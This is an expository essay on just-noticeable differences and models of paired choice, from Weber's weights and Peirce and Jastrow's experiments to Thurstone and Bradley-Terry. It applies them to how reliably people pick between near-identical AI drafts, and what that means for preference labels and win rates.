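# Just-noticeable differences and human choice between near-identical AI outputs

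## What a just-noticeable difference is

AI systems often produce more than one version of a text and let the user choose. For example, a tenant might ask for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler and get two drafts that make the same complaint in nearly the same words, except that one is slightly firmer in its last paragraph. The tenant reads both and sends one. If the tenant wanted a firm letter and noticed which draft was firmer, the choice made the more suitable letter more likely to be sent. If the tenant noticed no difference and picked the left-hand draft because it was on the left, the choice was no better than a coin flip. In that case the tenant formally made the choice, but the system had already determined what the landlord would read by the time it finished the drafts.

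Most real picks probably lie between those cases. A person who picks the better draft 75% of the time does much better than chance but still sends the worse letter one time in four. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people sense, have long studied how large a difference must be before people's choices track it. Their basic measure is the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest difference that a person detects at a stated rate. The usual rate is 75% correct in a choice between two things, and "JND" refers to this rate unless another is given.

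### Weber's weights and Fechner's logarithm

The German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber published the founding experiments in 1834. In one procedure, described by Ross (1997), he placed two weights in succession on matching parts of the left and right sides of the body, and increased the difference until the person could tell them apart. That smallest detectable difference is the JND, also called the difference threshold. Weber also tested people who lifted the weights. Brodie and Ross (1984), in *Sensorimotor mechanisms in weight discrimination*, report that Weber's subjects needed an average difference of about 1/3 of the weight when it merely pressed on the skin, but only about 1/14 when they lifted it.

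Those ratios are Weber fractions: the JND divided by the starting level. Weber's law is the claim that for a given sense the fraction stays constant, so that

dI = kI

where I is the starting level, dI is the JND and k is the Weber fraction. Take Weber's 1/14 for lifted weights. A person holding 700 g needs another 50 g to notice a change, and a person holding 1,400 g needs 100 g. The same 50 g that was just noticeable on the lighter weight will often go unnoticed on the heavier one.

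According to Ross, Weber offered little evidence for the law; Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, named it after him, gave it mathematical form and collected data on it. The fractions are also less fixed than textbooks suggest. Brodie and Ross blindfolded students, put a 50 g cylinder and a slightly heavier one on the palm in turn, and asked which was heavier. The threshold was about 5 g with normal lifting, a fraction of roughly 0.1, and about 7 g with the arm resting on the bench. Textbooks often give 0.02 for lifted weights, which Brodie and Ross trace to the best value from one subject in one condition. In the experiments that Ross reviews, cold hands raised the threshold for lifted weights by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and getting used to heavy weights beforehand raised the threshold for light ones by a factor of 2 to 6. A JND therefore depends on the person, the task and the conditions,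 and there is no reason to expect JNDs for drafts of a letter to be more stable than those for weights.

Even for simple stimuli, the law is an approximation over a middle range. Penconek (2025) reviews the departures from it in *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*. For dim lights, the fraction rises steeply. For pure tones, it drifts downward as the tone gets louder. In one well-known experiment, the fitted fraction was 0.463 × (I/I₀)^−0.072, where I is the tone's intensity and I₀ is the faintest audible intensity. This gives about 0.43 for a tone 5 decibels above I₀ and about 0.12 for one 80 decibels above it. The weight experiments don't show whether anything like the law holds for the *quality* of a text or a plan, which is a separate empirical question.

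Fechner wanted more than thresholds. He wanted a scale for sensation itself, and in 1860 Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics*, got there in two steps. He first assumed that a small increase in sensation, dS, is proportional to the *relative* increase in the stimulus:

dS = c · dI/I

Adding up these small increases from the threshold I₀, the level at which sensation begins, gives

S = c · log(I/I₀)

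which is Fechner's law: sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. His own illustration was a small table of logarithms. Going from 10 to 11, from 100 to 110 and from 1,000 to 1,100 raises the logarithm by the same 0.0414 each time, just as equal ratios of stimulus are meant to give equal steps of sensation.

Fechner's law is weakest where it adds up JNDs. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, identifies two assumptions that Fechner needed but could not test independently: that all JNDs feel equally large, and that they add up the way centimetres do. Critics attacked both in his lifetime. In the twentieth century, the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to judge when one sound was twice as loud as another, or one weight half as heavy, and compared their answers with counts of JNDs. He found that JNDs were not equal and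 proposed a power law in place of the logarithm. Psychologists still argue over how far the two laws can be reconciled. For choices between AI outputs, Weber's and Fechner's laws need to be treated separately, because one can measure how big a difference people reliably detect without assuming that ten such steps make a draft ten units better.

### Forced choice and the psychometric function

When people are asked to report whether they notice a difference, a cautious person and a bold one may perceive the same thing but report differently. Experimenters avoid this problem with a two-alternative forced choice. *Psychophysical measurements in children* (Witton, Talcott and Henning, 2017) describes the standard form, in which a listener hears two tones and must say which was higher. The listener can't answer "I can't tell", so someone who perceives no difference has to guess and will be right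 half the time. The experimenter varies the gap between the tones, puts the higher tone first or second equally often, and records the share of correct answers at each gap.

Plotting that share against the size of the gap gives the psychometric function. It typically starts near 50% for tiny differences, climbs through a middle region and flattens out near 100%. Witton and colleagues estimate that measuring the whole curve takes perhaps more than 100 trials at each of at least five well-chosen gaps. The curve may never reach 100%, because people lapse. Someone whose attention wanders on one trial in ten, and who guesses on those trials, will reach at most 95% even for differences that nobody could miss. Lapse rates in trained adults rarely approach 5%, but children in one of the group's studies got 19% of deliberately easy trials wrong. A person comparing their fortieth pair of drafts in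 an afternoon may well lapse at a rate closer to the children's.

To get a single threshold from the curve, the experimenter picks a percentage of correct answers and reads off the gap that produces it. The 75% point is a natural choice because it lies midway between guessing and a perfect score. It is also the expected score of someone who detects the difference on half the trials and guesses on the rest, getting half of those guesses right. But the listener's perception doesn't change abruptly at 75%. Many experiments use a "staircase" procedure, which makes the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after any mistake. It settles at the gap where the listener has a 50% chance of giving two correct answers in a row. This is the 70.7% point, because 0.707 × 0.707 is about 0.5. According to *A review of human sensory dynamics*, measured thresholds generally correspond to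 detection rates between 65% and 80%, depending on the method.

The size of a JND depends considerably on the percentage of correct answers used to define it. If the curve has the shape of a cumulative normal distribution, as researchers often assume, a person needs a gap about 2.4 times as large to be correct 85% of the time as to be correct 67% of the time. A JND reported without this percentage is therefore hard to compare with other JNDs.

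There could still be a lower boundary, below which a difference has no effect on choice. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow tested this in the 1880s. In *On Small Differences in Sensation*, they reasoned that below such a boundary people should be wrong exactly as often as right. If random error in judgment were the only obstacle, people should do slightly better than chance however small the difference.

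The two men served as their own subjects. A kilogram sat in the pan of an adapted post-office scale, which pressed on the subject's fingertip with a quarter of that weight. The operator either added a small weight and then removed it, or did the reverse, depending on the colour of a card from a shuffled pack. The subject had to say which order had been used and rate his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

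| Subject | Weights added to the kilogram | Trials with zero confidence | Correct on those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 15, 30 and 60 g | 706 of 1,125 | 62% |
| Jastrow | 15, 30 and 60 g | 1,123 of 1,975 | 70% |
| Jastrow, later series | 5, 10 and 20 g | 1,560 of 1,675 | 67% |

Guessing would have given 50%. The errors also followed the smooth curve that a theory of random error predicts, and Peirce and Jastrow concluded that the sharp threshold was a "false notion". They proposed measuring sensitivity by the difference at which a person errs one time in four, which is the 75% point again. The evidence comes from two practised observers and stops at differences of half a percent, so it cannot rule out a threshold below that. But it does show that a feeling of having no idea is a poor guide to whether a choice is random. When Jastrow switched to the smaller weights, he rated his confidence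 zero on 93% of trials, up from 57%, although practice had by then made his judgments more accurate. Similarly, a tenant who says that the two drafts "look the same" may still be picking the firmer one more often than chance would predict.

A scale can show which of two weights is heavier, but no instrument can show which of two letters is better. Researchers therefore often test whether choices are consistent, meaning that the same person picks the same draft again or that other people agree. But people can choose consistently without detecting any difference between the drafts. Brodie and Ross found that people tend to judge the second of two weights as heavier. In one of their experiments, with normal lifting, the threshold was 4.1 g when the heavier weight came second and 5.7 g when it came first. A reader who always favours the second draft will also choose consistently, and the experimenter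 can discover this bias only by swapping the order.

### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

Calling two AI outputs indistinguishable can mean that a person cannot tell them apart, that the person can tell them apart but cannot tell which is better, or that the outputs have the same consequences, so it makes no difference which one the person picks. People switch between these meanings, and an argument that is sound for one is often wrong for another.

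Suppose a clinic is replacing its booking system and an AI system offers two twelve-page project plans. They are identical except that the new system takes over on 3 June in one and on 13 June in the other. A manager who reads one after the other may well miss this and sincerely report that the plans are the same. A colleague who lays them side by side sees the two dates at once but doesn't know which to prefer, since the earlier date saves fees and the later one leaves more time for training. Neither knows that the licence for the old system runs out on 10 June, so the later plan would leave the clinic without a booking system for three days.

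If the old licence instead ran until December and the staff were already trained, the colleague would still see two different dates, but it would hardly matter which plan the clinic adopted. Two plans can also have different headings and different wording throughout, yet commit the clinic to the same tasks on the same days.

*Feature similarity* is how alike two outputs are in wording, appearance or structure. The *quality gap* is how much better one is than the other on the scale that matters to the chooser. Two outputs that differ only in a single date have almost total feature similarity, but the quality gap between them could be zero, or large enough to send someone to a clinic on a day it is closed. If people cannot tell two soups apart by taste, it is reasonable to conclude that a random pick between them matters little, because the experience is all there is. The same reasoning fails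 for plans, contracts or computer code, because their effects come later and do not depend on what the reader noticed.

Each meaning needs its own test. Asking "are these the same or different?" tests whether people can tell the outputs apart, and asking "which is better?" tests whether they can rank them. Finding out whether the consequences differ requires tracking what happens afterward. An even split on "which is better?" is ambiguous by itself, because the choosers may have seen no difference, seen one but been unable to rank the outputs, or not cared. Choice experiments with animals have the same problem. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, a meta-analysis of such experiments, cautions that an animal that fails to discriminate in its choices may still perceive the difference. For example, a foraging animal may return to an unrewarding option to explore.

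### What happens to the picks

The tenant's click can affect more than the boiler, because AI developers collect such choices. A *preference label* records which of two outputs for the same request a person picked. Developers train a *reward model* on many preference labels to predict which output people would pick. It gives each output a score, and developers can then train another AI system to produce outputs that score highly. A *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which people, or a model used in their place, pick one system's output over another's. A win rate of 50% means the two systems' outputs are picked equally often.

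Any randomness in the picks affects all of these. Suppose people who can see a difference prefer system A to system B 80% of the time, but in half of all comparisons the chooser sees no difference and guesses. The measured win rate is then 65%. It would also be 65% if choosers never guessed and preferred A 65% of the time, so the win rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

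## Mathematical models of choice between close options

Suppose 65% of people pick one draft of a letter over another. To work out from that figure how much better the preferred draft is, researchers need a model of why the other 35% picked differently. The most common models assume that a person's impression of each option varies from one reading to the next, and that the person picks whichever option seems better at the time. When the difference in quality is small, this variation often leads the person to pick the worse option.

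### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this idea into an equation in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting, children's drawings and school essays, so his law suits drafts of a letter better than Weber's does. He traced the JND to the fact that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions.

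Call the options A and B. On any one reading, the person's impression of A is a number X_A, which varies around an average S_A with standard deviation σ_A. The impression of B varies around S_B in the same way, with standard deviation σ_B. Both follow a normal distribution. The quality gap is D = S_A − S_B, and the person picks A whenever X_A − X_B is above zero. That difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean D and standard deviation

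s = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

where r is the correlation between the two impressions. It is positive if A tends to seem unusually good on the same occasions as B. The probability of picking A is therefore

p = Φ(D/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If D is zero, p is 0.5. Otherwise only the ratio matters, so doubling the gap helps the chooser exactly as much as halving the noise.

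D includes only differences that affect choosers' impressions. If choosers don't know about a flaw, such as the expired licence in the clinic example, their choices can't reveal it, no matter how many a researcher collects.

Strictly, Thurstone's law of comparative judgment describes one person who compares the same pair many times and is not allowed to answer "equal". Thurstone extended it to groups in which each person judges a pair once. He thought this was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens.

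### The 75% point on three scales

In the simplest version of the law, which Thurstone called Case V, both options have the same noise and the impressions are uncorrelated. If each option's noise is 1 unit, s is √2. Being right 75% of the time requires D/s = 0.674, so the JND is 0.674 × √2, or about 0.95. Psychologists call a gap measured in units of one option's noise d′ ("d-prime").

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a close relative of this model in 1952. Each option gets a score β, and

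p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

This model uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. The difference between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of picking A, so a 75% chance of picking A (odds of three to one) corresponds to a difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. Chess Elo ratings use the same curve, scaled so that a 400-point difference means odds of ten to one. On that scale, a 75% chance corresponds to a difference of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points.

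| Share picking the better option | Thurstone gap (d′) | Log-odds | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 4.60 | 798 |

For close options, Thurstone's model and Bradley and Terry's give nearly the same results. If their curves are lined up at 50% and 75%, they differ by less than half a percentage point everywhere in between. On either curve, a preference margin of 0.10, meaning a 60–40 split, corresponds to a gap of about 0.37 JND. The curves differ substantially only for large gaps. At five JNDs, a person errs about once in 2,700 choices under Thurstone's model and about once in 244 under Bradley and Terry's.

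### How likeness can make a choice easier

Two outputs can be more alike without being harder to choose between. In Thurstone's equation, D is the quality gap, while feature similarity affects the choice through the correlation r, and D and r can vary independently.

Thurstone saw two influences on r. It becomes positive if a judge in a generous mood overrates both handwriting specimens, and negative if a very fine specimen makes the other look worse. He thought it safe to set r to zero for complex specimens such as handwriting and drawings. That is reasonable for letters by different writers, but much less so for two AI drafts that share most of their sentences. The tenant's opinion of the shared sentences on a given reading will raise or lower both impressions together, so r should be high.

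If each option has noise of 1, the noise in the difference is

s = √(2(1 − r))

and it shrinks towards zero as the drafts become more alike. Take a quality gap of 0.5, about half a JND for unrelated options. With r = 0, the person picks the better draft 64% of the time. With r = 0.9 the figure is 87%, although the better draft is no better than before. The shared material has dropped out of the comparison, and with it most of the noise.

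Taken literally, the formula goes too far. It implies that people choose almost perfectly between two drafts that are identical except for a tiny improvement, because s is then almost zero. Real readers forget the first draft while reading the second, skim past the changed sentence, or waver about how much it matters. These are sources of comparison noise, which belongs to the judgment of the difference and does not disappear when the drafts share their text. If its standard deviation is t, then

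s = √(2(1 − r) + t²)

The figures below are an illustration with invented values, not measurements.

| Quality gap D | Correlation r | Better option picked, t = 0 | Better option picked, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 64% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 87% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | over 99.9% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 64% | 54% |

The bottom row is probably closest to what happens when someone asks an AI system for another version and gets nearly the same text back. A pick approaches chance when the gap shrinks faster than the noise. Here the gap is a tenth of what it was in the top row, but s falls only from 1.5 to 0.52 because of comparison noise, so the pick is close to a coin flip. Without comparison noise, s would also have fallen to a tenth and the person would do as well as in the top row.

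This can happen even without comparison noise. Suppose two drafts have twenty paragraphs each, the reader's impression of each paragraph varies independently, and the noise for a whole draft is 1. One draft is better by 0.05 in every paragraph where they differ. If all twenty differ, the gap is 1 and the reader picks the better draft 76% of the time. If only one differs, the gap is 20 times smaller but the noise is only √20, or about 4.5, times smaller, so the reader picks the better draft 56% of the time. If that one paragraph contained the whole gap of 1, the reader would almost never be wrong, provided they noticed the paragraph and knew how to judge it.

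A choice share of 64% fits both a gap of 0.5 between unrelated drafts and a gap of 0.05 between near-copies, so a single share can't distinguish these cases. Thurstone pointed out that if every pair may have its own correlation, each new pair adds an unknown as well as an observation, and there are always more unknowns than equations. He therefore assumed a single correlation, r, for the whole set, which will often be wrong for a collection that mixes near-copies with unrelated texts.

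### Experiments on similarity and ease of comparison

In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo tested the effect of similarity by asking prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) reproduces three of the rectangles, one slightly larger than the other two, which were equal in area. The inmates were right 85% of the time when the larger rectangle was paired with one of a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when it was paired with one of a different shape, even though the difference in area was the same. In Thurstone's model, the noise was about 2.4 times as great for the dissimilar pair. If the correlation r was zero for that pair, it was about 0.82 for the similar one.

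No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this. Inmates split evenly between the two equal rectangles, so those two must have the same score, and the larger one must then beat each of them equally often. More generally, the Bradley-Terry model implies *strong transitivity*: if people usually pick A over B and B over C, they must pick A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. He and Natenzon review cases that break this rule, including Caltech students' choices between gambles and female túngara frogs' choices of mates. In the gambling experiment, the researchers adjusted a safe and a risky gamble until each student liked them about equally, then added a third gamble that was better than the safe one in every respect. Students picked the third gamble over the safe one 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time.

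He and Natenzon also recount a story that economists credit to L. J. Savage. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell, and the child still cannot decide between it and the pony. But when asked to choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell. The bell is worth the same in both comparisons, but it is easy to see only when the options are otherwise identical.

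The formula that He and Natenzon analyse allows for this:

p = F( (u_A − u_B) / d(A, B) )

Here u is the value of an option, F is any rising curve that is symmetric around 50%, and d measures how differentiated the options are. d must behave like a distance, so going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. Thurstone's law is the special case in which F is Φ and d is the standard deviation s. He and Natenzon proved that the formula has exactly one testable consequence, *moderate transitivity*. For example, if people pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, they must pick A over C more than 60% of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 80%. The choices involving rectangles, gambles and frogs all satisfy moderate transitivity.

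The formula doesn't specify how to measure d. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) proposes that a comparison is hard when the options have large advantages in opposite directions. For options with several features, its measure is the difference in total value divided by the sum of the absolute differences on each feature. In one example, two options score (10, 7, 9) and (3, 15, 5) on three equally important features. Their totals are 26 and 23, a gap of 3, and the features differ by 7, 8 and 4, so the ratio is 3/19, or 0.16. Changing the first option to (3, 14, 9) keeps its total at 26, but the features now differ by only 0, 1 and 4, so the ratio rises to 0.6 and the choice should be much easier.

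Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on gambles, delayed payments and goods whose value they had fixed in advance. People were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict their own earlier choice when the tradeoffs were most severe than when they were mildest. They also took longer, felt less sure and made more errors on problems with more severe tradeoffs. This is good evidence that similarity and the gap in value affect choices separately when the options are described by a few explicit numbers. A letter doesn't come with a list of its features, so its reader has to find the differences before weighing them.

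That matters most for near-copies. If two drafts are identical except that one has a single slightly better sentence, there is no tradeoff, and Shubatt and Yang's ratio takes its maximum value of 1 however slight the improvement. Their formula includes a constant rate of random slips, but it treats trivial and large improvements as equally easy to spot, and they acknowledge that it ignores how transparent an advantage is. He and Natenzon's more general formula can allow for comparison noise, because d can have a minimum for any two different options.

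Shubatt and Yang's theory also covers choices among three or more options, where difficulty can bias choices as well as make them less consistent. Suppose an AI system offers a firm letter, a friendly letter and a clumsier copy of the friendly one. The tenant finds it hard to rank the firm letter against the friendly one, but can easily see that the friendly letter is better than its clumsy copy. In the model, this easy comparison counts as evidence for the friendly letter. If the main comparison is hard enough, the tenant will pick the friendly letter over the firm one more than half the time, even if the firm one is better. Researchers have documented such "decoy" effects in choices between products.

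### When people disagree with each other

Most choice data pool many people, so apparent randomness can come from stable differences in taste. If 60% of people pick draft A, each person might have a 60% chance of picking it, or 60% might always pick it and 40% never. Si (2026) showed in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that such differences can also produce the patterns that researchers had interpreted as signs that options were hard to compare.

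One of Si's examples comes from an experiment in which 31 people chose between snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time, which violates strong transitivity. This could mean that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit, but the same figures would arise even if nobody found any comparison hard, provided that about half the people always preferred chocolate, the others always preferred fruit, and most of them liked KitKat better than M&M's. A separate task, in which people said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a reference chocolate bar, supports the second explanation. Of the 31 people, 26 never changed their answer about either Fruit Snacks or M&M's. Nine of those 26 preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six did the opposite.

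Si then analysed 192,000 judgments of which of two distorted images looked more like an original. If everyone is assumed to perceive images alike, about 30% of all sets of three images violate strong transitivity. A model that lets people perceive images differently leaves only 0.1% of the sets unexplained. Its better fit is not due to greater flexibility, because with five options it can produce 4.8% of all conceivable patterns of shares, compared with 11.7% for the loosest model in which everyone agrees and some comparisons are harder than others.

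The same objection applies to the rectangles. The shares of 85%, 67% and 50% would occur without any randomness if a third of the inmates consistently saw the odd-shaped rectangle as the largest and the rest split suitably among other fixed rankings. These differences could come from perception rather than taste, since some people might reliably overestimate the size of tall shapes.

Differences between people can't explain everything. Si notes that if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, no mixture of people who find all comparisons equally easy would choose A over C only 60% of the time. Shubatt and Yang's main result concerns people who choose differently when they see the same problem again, which stable tastes don't predict. So the similarity effect is probably real within individuals, but pooled choices exaggerate or mimic it to an unknown extent. When one tenant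 chooses between two drafts, only the tenant's own inconsistency makes the choice random. If a developer averages over thousands of users, a 50–50 split could mean that every user guessed or that half of them firmly preferred each output.

### Indifference margins and ties

All the models so far let even the tiniest gap influence choice. Luce (1956) took a different approach in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. He argued that because people do not discriminate perfectly between values, someone can be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but not between A and C. Economists had ruled this out by assuming that indifference is transitive.

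In the basic form of Luce's *semiorder*, a person prefers the option with the higher value if the two values differ by more than a fixed amount, called the indifference margin, and is otherwise indifferent. Suppose the margin is 1 and three drafts have values of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The person is indifferent between the first and second drafts and between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. A researcher who treated each indifferent response as meaning that two drafts were equal in value would wrongly conclude that all three are equally good.

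Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model add ties to random choice. Write a and b for the options' strengths, where a = e^β_A and b = e^β_B, so that the original model gives A a probability of a/(a + b). In the version that P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published in 1967, A wins with probability

a / (a + θb)

and B wins with probability b/(b + θa), where θ is at least 1. The remaining cases are ties. This amounts to Luce's margin with noise added: the person forms a noisy impression of the difference and declares a tie if it falls within ln θ of zero. Roger Davidson's version of 1970 instead gives A a probability of

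a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

and a tie a probability of ν√(ab) divided by the same sum, where ν sets how common ties are. In this model ties take the same proportion of picks from both options, so the odds among the remaining picks stay at a to b.

The choice of model affects what a researcher should do with ties. With θ = 2 and ν = 1, both models produce ties in a third of comparisons between equal options. If two options are one JND apart, a forced choice goes to the better one 75% of the time. When ties are allowed, people under Rao and Kupper's model pick the better option 60% of the time, declare a tie 26% of the time and pick the worse one 14% of the time. Under Davidson's model, the figures are about 52%, 30% and 17%. Discarding the ties gives the better option 75% of the remaining choices under Davidson's model, but 81% under Rao and Kupper's. Counting each tie as half a win for each side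 gives 67% under Davidson's model and 73% under Rao and Kupper's, both below the forced-choice rate of 75%.

### A chain of ten small revisions

The difference between a fixed margin and a smooth curve matters most when small changes add up. Suppose an AI system revises a letter ten times, and each version is half a JND better than the one before. A person comparing neighbouring versions picks the better one about 63% of the time and has a 1% chance of getting all ten comparisons right. But the first and last versions are five JNDs apart, and almost anyone could tell which is better.

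The table compares this with a fixed margin of one JND, assuming that people guess when they are indifferent. In the last column, the noise can differ between pairs. Each revision there rewrites a different tenth of the letter, so versions further apart share less text.

| Versions apart | Fixed margin | Smooth curve, constant noise | Smooth curve, noise grows with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
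| 2 | 50% | 75% | 68% |
| 4 | 100% | 91% | 75% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.96% | 86% |

A researcher could tell the first two columns apart by testing neighbouring versions. About 110 independent choices would usually be enough to distinguish 63% from 50%. Peirce and Jastrow in effect ran this test for pressure on a fingertip, and a fixed margin did not fit their results. A margin that varies from moment to moment would also smooth out the curve, but people should then beat chance only when the difference exceeds the margin and they notice it. The two men beat chance even on trials where they reported no confidence.

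A margin may still describe what people *say* when they are allowed to call two options equal. Rao and Kupper's model uses a smooth curve for impressions and a margin for declaring a tie. This seems the more plausible model for AI drafts as well, though results from fingertip experiments can't show whether it applies to them.

The last column of the table shows why adding up JNDs can mislead. The ten steps are the same as before, but the first and last versions no longer share any text, and the noise in comparing them is √10 times as large as for neighbours. People pick the better one 86% of the time instead of almost always. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone raised a related objection to scales that treat all JNDs as equal. He imagined three handwriting specimens, each harder to judge than the last. The second beats the first 71% of the time and the third beats the second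 equally often, but the second gap is 1.5 times as large as the first because the later specimens are more ambiguous. He thought it was safe to assume uniform ambiguity for lifted weights, but that the assumption was unlikely to hold for English compositions.

Margins can also produce circular preferences if they apply to each feature separately. Suppose the tenant wants a firm but short letter, and each revision makes it noticeably firmer and ten words longer. Ten words are too few to matter, so the tenant prefers each new version to the last. After ten revisions the letter is a hundred words longer, and the tenant may prefer the original. No model that gives each version a single value allows such circular preferences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that people make circular choices consistently and predictably under certain experimental conditions.

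The same arithmetic applies when the revisions make the letter worse. If the system offers ten changes in a row, each half a JND worse than the tenant's current version, and the noise is constant, the tenant accepts 37% of them, or between three and four, and ends up with a letter about 1.8 JNDs worse than the original. If the tenant were guessing, it would be 2.5 JNDs worse. None of the individual choices looked important, but a tenant comparing a letter 1.8 JNDs worse with the original would pick the original about 89% of the time.

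## Experiments on whether the threshold grows with quality

If Weber's law holds for quality as it does for weight, a change of a given size is harder to notice in an excellent letter than in a poor one. Most of the calculations for the ten revised letters assumed that it is equally easy to notice in both. Suppose researchers could score letters on a scale with a true zero, and readers only just noticed an improvement from 20 to 25. Under Weber's law, the JND would be a quarter of the starting score, so a letter that scores 80 would have to reach 100 before readers noticed. People's picks between AI outputs would then become more random as the outputs got better, even if the gaps between them stayed the same size.

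*High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity* (Shevlin, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments that point against the idea that people become less sensitive to differences in value as values rise. Many people find this idea plausible. The paper gives the example of money, where the difference between $11 and $12 supposedly feels smaller than the difference between $1 and $2. Psychologists still disagree about why the experiments didn't show this pattern.

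### Predictions for accuracy and speed

Accuracy could fall at high quality for several reasons, and response times help to tell them apart. Psychologists often use the *drift diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the difference between two options until the total reaches the boundary for one of them. The *drift rate* is the average speed at which the total moves towards the better option's boundary, and it increases with the gap. The distance between the boundaries represents caution. When they are farther apart, the person needs more evidence, decides more slowly and makes fewer errors.

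If people's internal scale of value is compressed, like Fechner's logarithm, the same gap feels smaller near the top. This lowers the drift rate, so people choose more slowly and less accurately. If noise grows with value instead, people are less accurate but faster, because a noisier running total of evidence reaches a decision boundary sooner and is more likely to reach the wrong one. Accuracy alone can hardly separate the two explanations. If readers pick the letter scoring 25 over the one scoring 20 in 75% of cases, a logarithmic scale and noise proportional to the score both imply that they pick 85 over 80 in 57% of cases.

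People might also choose less carefully between good options because either would do, or be more motivated because the options seem to matter more. Extra motivation could raise the drift rate by improving concentration, or it could make people more cautious. The table shows what should happen if both options improve but the gap between them stays the same.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
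| Only the gap matters | Same | Same |
| Compressed value scale | Lower | Slower |
| Noise grows with value | Lower | Faster |
| Less caution | Lower | Faster |
| More motivation, through concentration | Higher | Faster |
| More motivation, through caution | Higher | Slower |

Less caution can be sensible. Pirrone, Wen and Li (2018), in *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making*, describe it as giving up a negligible amount of accuracy to avoid getting stuck on a hard decision. Steverson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards reveals the cost-structure*, proved that the best strategy depends on how waiting reduces the reward. If each second subtracts a fixed amount, adding the same value to both options should not change how long an ideal chooser deliberates. If each second removes a fixed percentage, the chooser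 loses more by waiting when the options are better, and so decides sooner. They then had 80 people choose between lotteries. Adding $3 to the expected value of both lotteries sped up choices about as much as widening the gap between them by $1.08.

### Brightness, loudness and correlation

For simple stimuli, the absolute size of the JND grows with intensity, though not always in proportion. In 15 experiments on loudness that Penconek cites, Weber's law held between 10 and 40 decibels. Below 10 decibels people needed a larger percentage difference, and above 40 they needed a steadily smaller one. In the tone experiment described earlier, the JND grew about nine-million-fold as intensity rose about 30-million-fold, so the Weber fraction fell.

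The departure at low intensities has a simple description, which Fechner proposed: the JND is kI plus a constant. The constant matters little for a bright light but dominates for a dim one. Namboodiri, Mihalas and Hussain Shuler (2014), in *A temporal basis for Weber's law in value perception*, derived a similar pattern for the size of a reward, such as an amount of water that an animal drinks at a steady rate. In their model the brain adds up the incoming signal over time, and the noise relative to the size of the reward is

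√(σ²/2a + b²/r)

where r is the reward's size, a is the rate at which it arrives, b is the noise in the signal and σ is the noise in the brain's running total. For large rewards the second term almost vanishes and the relative noise is constant, as Weber's law requires. For small rewards the relative noise is higher. This is a reason to expect Weber's law for value, but only for rewards that people or animals take in as a quantity, which is a poor description of how anyone judges a letter.

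Researchers have also found Weber-like scaling with scatterplots, a more complex display. A scatterplot shows pairs of measurements as dots, and their correlation runs from 0 for a shapeless cloud to 1 for dots on a straight line. In *The Perception of Correlation in Scatterplots*, Rensink and Baldridge (2010) showed 20 people two scatterplots side by side, each with 100 dots, and asked which had the higher correlation. They made the difference 0.01 smaller after each correct answer and 0.03 larger after each error, so the procedure settled where people were right 75% of the time. They drew new dots for every trial so that nobody could rely on a particular pattern.

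The average thresholds fell almost exactly on a straight line:

JND = k(1/b − r)

Here r is the midpoint of the two correlations, k is 0.24 and b is 0.907. At a midpoint of 0.3 people needed a difference of about 0.19, but at 0.8 they needed only 0.07. Fechner's method of adding up JNDs also worked unusually well. It implies that a correlation of about 0.77 looks halfway between 0 and 1, close to the 0.74 or so that people chose when they adjusted a scatterplot.

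The threshold here shrinks as the correlation rises. It is proportional to the distance from a point just beyond perfect correlation, so it grows roughly with the amount of scatter, as the threshold for weight grows with weight. The same could be true of drafts. If readers judge a letter by its mistakes, going from two mistakes to one should be easier to notice than going from twelve to eleven, so excellent letters would be easier to tell apart than poor ones. Weber's law therefore can't predict how the threshold changes with quality until someone specifies what readers are tracking. The direction varies even among simple features of charts. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, a Seoul National University study, reports that people discriminate areas and lengths best at low values but luminance best near the bright end.

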